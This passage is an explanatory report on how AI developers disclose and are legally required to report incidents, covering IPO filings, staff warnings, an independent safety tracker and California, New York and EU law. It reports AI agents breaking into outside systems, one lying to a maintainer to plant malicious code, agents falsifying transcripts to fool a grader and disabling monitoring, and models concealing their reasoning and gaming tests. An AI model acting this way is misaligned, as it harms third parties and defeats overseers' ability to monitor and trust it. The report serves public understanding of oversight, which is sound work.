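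Anthropic's share-sale documents discuss the danger at length. A draft prospectus that circulated in September gave about 80 of its 261 pages to risk factors. The version filed on 26 October gave them a slightly smaller share, 93 of 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In the filing, Anthropic warns that models may gain access to other organisations' systems against a user's intent, and that the consequences could become more severe as models act more independently. In the draft, it also conceded that models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

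Such sections are partly routine. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks. A long list also protects a company if investors later complain that they weren't warned. The specific disclosures are more useful. The filing says the sessions in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and that in one of them the model found a stored password, gained administrator access to a stranger's system and changed its settings. It also says Anthropic delayed training a new base model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft, and warns that such pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors.

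In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. An S-1 is the form a company files to register its shares in the United States. He reads this one as Anthropic wanting credit for a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. Being candid about safety with investors is awkward, because spending on caution leaves less money for them.

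#### What investors did

The incidents did not stop Anthropic's share sale. Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* reports that demand for the shares exceeded $500 billion and that Anthropic raised $93.5 billion, the most in any public offering. Customers seem to have stayed too. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, when it disclosed all four incidents. thezvi considers this disappointing by the company's standards, but mainly blames models that people disliked and stronger competition from OpenAI. Nobody can say what demand or revenue would have been without the disclosures, so they may have caused a modest loss, but these figures rule out a crippling one.

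Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price of $83 on 24 November, the day Axios published staff warnings about unreleased models. More than half of the drop from the first day's close came before the Axios report. The shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day, and Mint's figures imply a close of about $87.70 on 23 November. They fell as low as $79.42 on the 24th. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* attributes the fall to a wider sell-off in technology shares, high valuations and the cost of data centres. Mint mentions public scrutiny of AI safety only as background.

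OpenAI's case is clearer, though it shows the effect of the risks themselves more than the effect of reporting them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signalled in September that the company would not go public while safety risks were mounting, according to the L.A. Times. Mint reports that the company does not plan to go public before 2027. Keeping quiet can prevent bad headlines, but not this sort of delay if the models really are hard to control.

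Staying silent also doesn't protect a developer from the effects of other companies' incidents. Anthropic warned in its filing that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives each company a reason to want its rivals' models to be safe, and a less admirable reason to want its rivals to keep quiet.

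### Testers

A tester that reports something embarrassing may lose access to the next model. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents initially runs for eight weeks and can continue only if both sides consent, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The agreement gives METR broad access, including transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents and permission for employees to share confidential information. The terms are better than those OpenAI gave for the Hugging Face inquiry, but Anthropic can still decline to extend the agreement.

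The closest thing to evidence of lost access is a Financial Times report, relayed by Muncaster, that AISI did not have access to Mythos 5.1, the successor to the model that had behaved worst in AISI's July test. Other testers may well find this worrying. But the order of events doesn't establish that AISI lacked access because of what it published in August. A developer may withhold a model for security or legal reasons, or because a tester has just admitted to leaving its internet connection open.

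Shutting out a critical tester also hurts the developer, because outsiders are more likely to believe good results from a tester that has published bad ones.

### Staff

Employees know whether their company has tested for misbehavior and what it found, and they could tell others, so secrecy is less safe than in Dye's model. This matters most for unreleased models, where there may be no victim or outside tester to report a problem.

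On 24 November 2026 Axios reported warnings from more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* summarises their claims that some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, and that these models had sometimes been difficult or impossible to control during tests. One researcher said that if developers keep making models smarter until they surpass people, the models will be able "to trick us successfully".

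Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use. They thought part of the problem was that reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, which can teach them to game the tests and get around their restrictions. OpenAI had found something similar when it examined the training behind the Hugging Face attack.

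Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* quotes the report's statement that they "feel executives have become out of touch with the severity of safety risks". An Anthropic researcher had already resigned by September over fears that the industry was moving too fast.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security. Neither company disputed that models had misled their monitors, at least as these articles report their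 replies. Anthropic also conceded its critics' frequent point that internal use carries risks. But the companies were making promises about future releases, while the employees were mostly describing what had already happened in tests.

The claims are hard to weigh because the sources are anonymous and the summaries give no model names, dates or transcripts. An outsider can't tell whether "deceptive explanations" means something like the falsified records in the Hugging Face case or something milder. But a company would struggle to dismiss two dozen people as a few malcontents. In response to the report, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to put off action until the following year. A developer that publishes its own account first can at least include the evidence that these summaries lack.

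### A public tracker

Outsiders can also rely less on disclosure by running their own tests. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes safety results for models from many developers. The company says it pays for these public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and follows a published policy on conflicts of interest. Anyone may reuse the results if they credit the source. A developer can't withhold a bad score on such a tracker, so readers don't have to interpret the developer's silence.

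The tracker has 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored without doing the task, much as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July. Another measures indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these results:

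| Model | Developer | Reward hacking | Compromised by prompt injection within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | – | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | – | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | – | 94.3% |

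OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with the most publicised incidents of the summer, had the seven best-ranked models for reward hacking. Headlines are therefore a poor guide to whose models cheat most, since they partly reflect who looked for misbehaviour and who published it. But good results on this test don't show that the two companies' models are safe in other settings. The test uses 25 scenarios, whereas OpenAI's agents went wrong over several days in a huge group. Google's newer models did best on prompt injection, although its Flash model did very badly on reward hacking, so an overall ranking of developers would hide such differences.

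Gray Swan's results call for some caution. Its own announcement gives a range of 0.7 to 9.5 per cent for the best models on reward hacking and lists an earlier Astra, whereas iAfrica and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* give 0.8 per cent as the lowest rate, for GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures may come from different versions of the results. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to some of the AI labs it scores. It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, although Nvidia's own model scored worst on prompt injection. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the tests that ranked OpenAI first.

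Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. That would require developers to care about their scores, and neither iAfrica nor UA.News reports a response from any of them. Customers may care sooner, particularly those who want to run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on their own computers without the developer's filters. The tracker can't show what a developer has found in its private transcripts or how its unreleased models behave.

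## What the law requires developers to report

In summer 2026, California and the European Union both had laws in force that can require a developer to report what it finds in its private transcripts. But California concluded that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold in its law, and European law is unclear about attacks by unreleased models. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

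### What counts as an incident

California's law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The company must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these events:

- Someone gets at a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
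- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing something on a short list, which includes carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control.

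When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) listed examples of what companies would have to report, including "cyberattacks or unsafe behavior by autonomous AI systems." Readers could reasonably have expected the law to cover the events of the following summer.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, reached its final form on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the last amendments brought some key definitions into line with California's. New York gives developers much less time to report than California does, but the shorter deadline will help little if few incidents qualify for reporting.

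The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls in this category. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for providers that sign it: two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

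The table compares the three sets of rules. The law firm Davis Polk identifies the New York department that will receive reports. The 72-hour deadline comes from another law firm, Fisher Phillips, which wrote before the final amendments. The New York penalties are the ones the governor's office announced in December 2025.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duty from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
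| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Annual reports from a new state office | No duty to publish |
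| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California shortens its deadline to 24 hours and requires the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority. California can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller ones must report but can't be fined for failing to. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, but the EU could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack.

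### California's definition applied

None of Anthropic's three incidents injured anyone or came near $1 billion in damage. SB 53 includes autonomous cyberattacks on its list, but its damage threshold is too high to cover these three.

The AISI test falls outside SB 53's reporting requirement for a different reason. Mythos 5 lied to a software maintainer to attack his project, inventing people to vouch for malicious code, but the law covers only deception of the model's developer.

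The Hugging Face attack comes closer to meeting the reporting threshold, because OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their transcripts to fool a grader they thought OpenAI was running. It is unclear whether a test's grader is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring", or how anyone would show that the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state thinks the attack did not meet the threshold.

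The same clause may apply to a later finding. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this during ordinary work, OpenAI would have had to consider whether it was required to report the incident. If they did it in a stress test of the monitors, the exception for evaluations would probably apply.

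#### Harm during a test

Under SB 53, harm that occurs during a test can be reportable. The law makes an exception for evaluations only in its deception clause, and only for tests designed to elicit that deception. AISI's and Irregular's tests were designed to elicit hacking, so this exception doesn't cover them. If a model caused a death during a permissive test, the developer would have to report it, regardless of which safeguards were active. Context framing can influence how the public sees a finding, but it would rarely remove the duty to report it.

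SB 53 covers unreleased models because it defines the models it covers by the amount of computing used to train them. The official report form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. After the AISI test, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told The Indian Express that the versions tested were not available to the general public, but that would not affect the reporting duty in California.

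A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but giving a model to an outside tester does not count as deployment. For a model that only staff and testers use, a large developer must send summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to the state, normally every three months. The summaries stay confidential.

#### When the tester finds the problem

A developer must report an incident involving its model within 15 days of discovering it, even if someone else ran the test. AISI told OpenAI about its case on 3 August, so OpenAI's deadline would have been 18 August if the incident had qualified. SB 53 did not require AISI to tell California or OpenAI. AISI could have used the form that the state must provide for the public, but the state is required to review only developers' reports.

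SB 53 does not define "discovering", so its meaning is open to dispute. Anthropic held the transcript of its January incident for months before anyone found the break-in. On a natural reading, the 15-day reporting period would have begun only in August, so a developer that is slow to read its transcripts can report an incident late without breaking the law. It is harder to say what should happen when one team sees something alarming but does not recognise its importance, as happened at OpenAI in May.

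Anthropic identified its first three incidents by 24 July and published them six days later. That timing would have met California's deadline comfortably. Under a 72-hour rule, Anthropic would have had to file by 27 July, the day it notified the affected organisations.

#### Whether anyone filed a report

No report to California about any of the summer's incidents appears to be public. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so one could exist without the public knowing. The annual summary will not name companies, but if it shows no incidents for 2026, readers will know that the state reviewed none that qualified.

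Two other provisions of SB 53 could apply to a developer whose incident falls below the threshold. A large developer must follow its own published safety framework, so it can face a penalty for breaking a commitment that the law did not require. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Anthropic's July claims about what Claude believed, which it later withdrew, would probably not violate this rule, because they were about particular break-ins and the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

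### The same incidents in Europe

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the EU AI Act but that future incidents may not be. One reason is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some of the agents in that attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. An identical attack carried out entirely by the research model that was also involved might have fallen outside the Act.

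The Act could therefore cover some of the models in Anthropic's three incidents and not others. Opus 4.7 was on general sale, so the Act plausibly applied to it. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 only to selected partners, so whether the Act applied may depend on whether any of them were in the EU. The case for exemption is strongest for the third model, which was for internal research.

The harm is just as hard to classify. The Act's four harms do not include cyberattacks as such, but the code of practice gives signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches and mentions cyberattacks as an example. A signatory whose model breaks into a company might conclude that it must report the break-in under the code but not under the Act. The break-in might count as a breach of fundamental rights if the data Opus 4.7 reached included personal information about Europeans, but Anthropic has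 not said what the data contained.

AISI's case looks weaker because the Act requires an incident to lead to harm, and AISI found none. A law with that requirement will miss an attack that failed only because a maintainer was paying attention.

### What official inquiries have obtained

No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (Random Lengths News, September 2026). In July, the FBI declined to tell The National whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities about the attack (*Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, 2026). Hugging Face said it had itself reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

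State officials therefore had to ask for information. A coalition that included Iowa's attorney general demanded answers from OpenAI. In August, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

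California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* discloses that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A Senate letter of 9 September had asked for a list of such cases. OpenAI gave California the number but, according to the complaint, refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

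The complaint describes the rest of OpenAI's answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab had identified.

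The number is hard to interpret without a definition of "loss of control", which could mean anything from a brief, harmless connection to the internet to an attack lasting days. The number also can't be compared with the tens of thousands of mostly milder cases that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining in September.

Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older and broader than SB 53 and avoid its threshold. He argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered anyone with an internet-connected computer. The state wants more than a fine. It is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. If the case goes ahead, the state can also ask the judge to enforce its demands for documents, and the public may learn more from those documents than it would have from any incident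 report.

Some critics expected a criminal investigation. Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote that she would have expected someone to go to prison, The National reported. US computer-crime law generally punishes people who intend to gain unauthorised access, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended this. The law also doesn't require intruders to report themselves.

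### Employees and testers who speak up

SB 53 protects some employees who report a danger. A developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

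But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. An engineer on another team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. The general law may be little help if the company wasn't legally required to report the incident.

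Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who the law protects. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, changes to the bill included removing contractors and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The special protections for AI workers would have given little help to the people who spoke to Axios in November, because they do not cover disclosures to journalists.

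Outside testers have even less protection. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic work for METR, so SB 53's protection for employees does not apply to them. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but it does not entitle those evaluators to publish their findings. If a tester publishes against a developer's wishes, the tester's legal position depends on its contract with the developer.

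Security researchers have somewhat more legal protection. Since 2022, US Department of Justice policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, and copyright law has an exemption for such research. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to add a similar exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI models. Even that exemption would not have stopped a developer from closing a tester's account.

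### Air accidents and software flaws

US aircraft operators must report much smaller events than SB 53 covers. They must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and of certain serious incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. They must also report damage of more than $25,000 to property other than the aircraft. California's figure for a catastrophic risk is $1 billion, which is 40,000 times higher.

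Operators must also preserve the wreckage and the flight recorders. SB 53 requires AI developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but it doesn't require them to keep transcripts, their equivalent of flight recorders. It would not have stopped OpenAI from erasing its agents' early messages.

Aviation also limits the use of safety information to punish people or hold them liable. Courts may not admit an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. AI developers get no comparable benefit from reporting an incident. California's emergency office may pass their reports to the Legislature, the federal government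 or state agencies, and SB 53 has no provision for leniency toward developers who report.

Coordinated disclosure of software flaws works without an investigator. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a date for publication. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established clearing house for such reports, allows 45. The researcher will usually publish at the deadline even if the maker hasn't fixed the flaw, so the maker has to hurry.

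The researcher can set the terms because anyone with a copy of the software can look for flaws in it. An outside tester usually needs the developer's permission to run a powerful AI model, and always does for an unreleased one. A software maker can send every customer a patch that fixes a particular flaw, but an AI developer may have to retrain a model to change how it tends to behave, and may still not know whether the training worked.

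Coordinated disclosure can work for AI when the tester controls the evidence. In July, for example, AISI had its own transcripts and could publish without anyone's permission. But it did not wait weeks for a fix, because people outside had already received malicious code and needed a warning.

### The case against compulsion

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed SB 53, arguing that it would make developers spend time on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times. The break-ins in the summer of 2026 were actual and demonstrable, but developers did not have to report them because the law was written for a much larger hypothetical disaster. The group's objection is therefore a better argument for lowering the reporting threshold than for having no law.

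Over-reporting is a more serious problem. If developers had to report every unsanctioned action, the few serious cases would be hard to find among the tens of thousands at OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies would also have an incentive to report everything so that nobody could accuse them of hiding something, and an emergency office with few AI specialists could not read it all. Aviation rules address this partly by listing the events that require immediate notice. A similar list for AI might include any unauthorised entry into an outsider's system, which would have covered the summer's break-ins without requiring a report each time a model cheated on a test.

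Because SB 53's duty to report begins when a developer discovers an incident, a heavier penalty could also give developers more reason not to look for incidents. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation. This would partly solve the problem, because developers could no longer avoid the duty to report by leaving transcripts unread, but the state would still have to judge whether the monitoring was adequate.

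Companies may also become less candid in their technical reports if officials use their disclosures against them. Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own publications, including its October disclosure about agents that could disable monitoring. One remedy, used in aviation, would be to keep certain safety reports out of lawsuits while still allowing the underlying facts as evidence. That would be a considerable concession to the companies, and hard to defend if they had broken promises to the public, as Bonta alleges OpenAI did.

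### Changes under discussion

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before the state commits to stricter rules. They trust developers to design their own safety practices and want public bodies to verify the results. But they say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This qualification is significant because the law produced no known report about the most important incidents of its first year.

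On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hacks like those of the summer. The order itself created no new duties for developers.

According to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both support widening reporting to include cases in which a model gets around its safeguards or acts beyond its permissions. Which incidents are covered will depend on the wording. In the post Engadget quoted, OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack and at least two of Anthropic's three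 incidents. Because it includes the word "could", it might also cover Mythos 5's failed attack in the AISI test. It might not cover Meta's case, in which the model altered a website's database, unless the model also exposed confidential information.

Audits could catch some problems that developers do not report. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. In California, Newsom told officials to speed up SB 813 and AB 1405, two laws on outside oversight and independent audits. According to Random Lengths News, he also asked for advice on requiring developers to host an independent verification organisation in their labs.

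Anthropic and OpenAI differ on how audits should work. Anthropic proposed that a state-managed fund pay the evaluators, so that developers would no longer pay the organisations that judge them. It also wants developers to publish risk reports at least every six months. OpenAI proposed annual audits of whether a company follows its own rules and the law, with separate technical reviews when serious risks appear during training, testing or internal use. An annual audit alone could easily have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents used, because the attack on Hugging Face came less than ten weeks after an agent left the first file in the package store.
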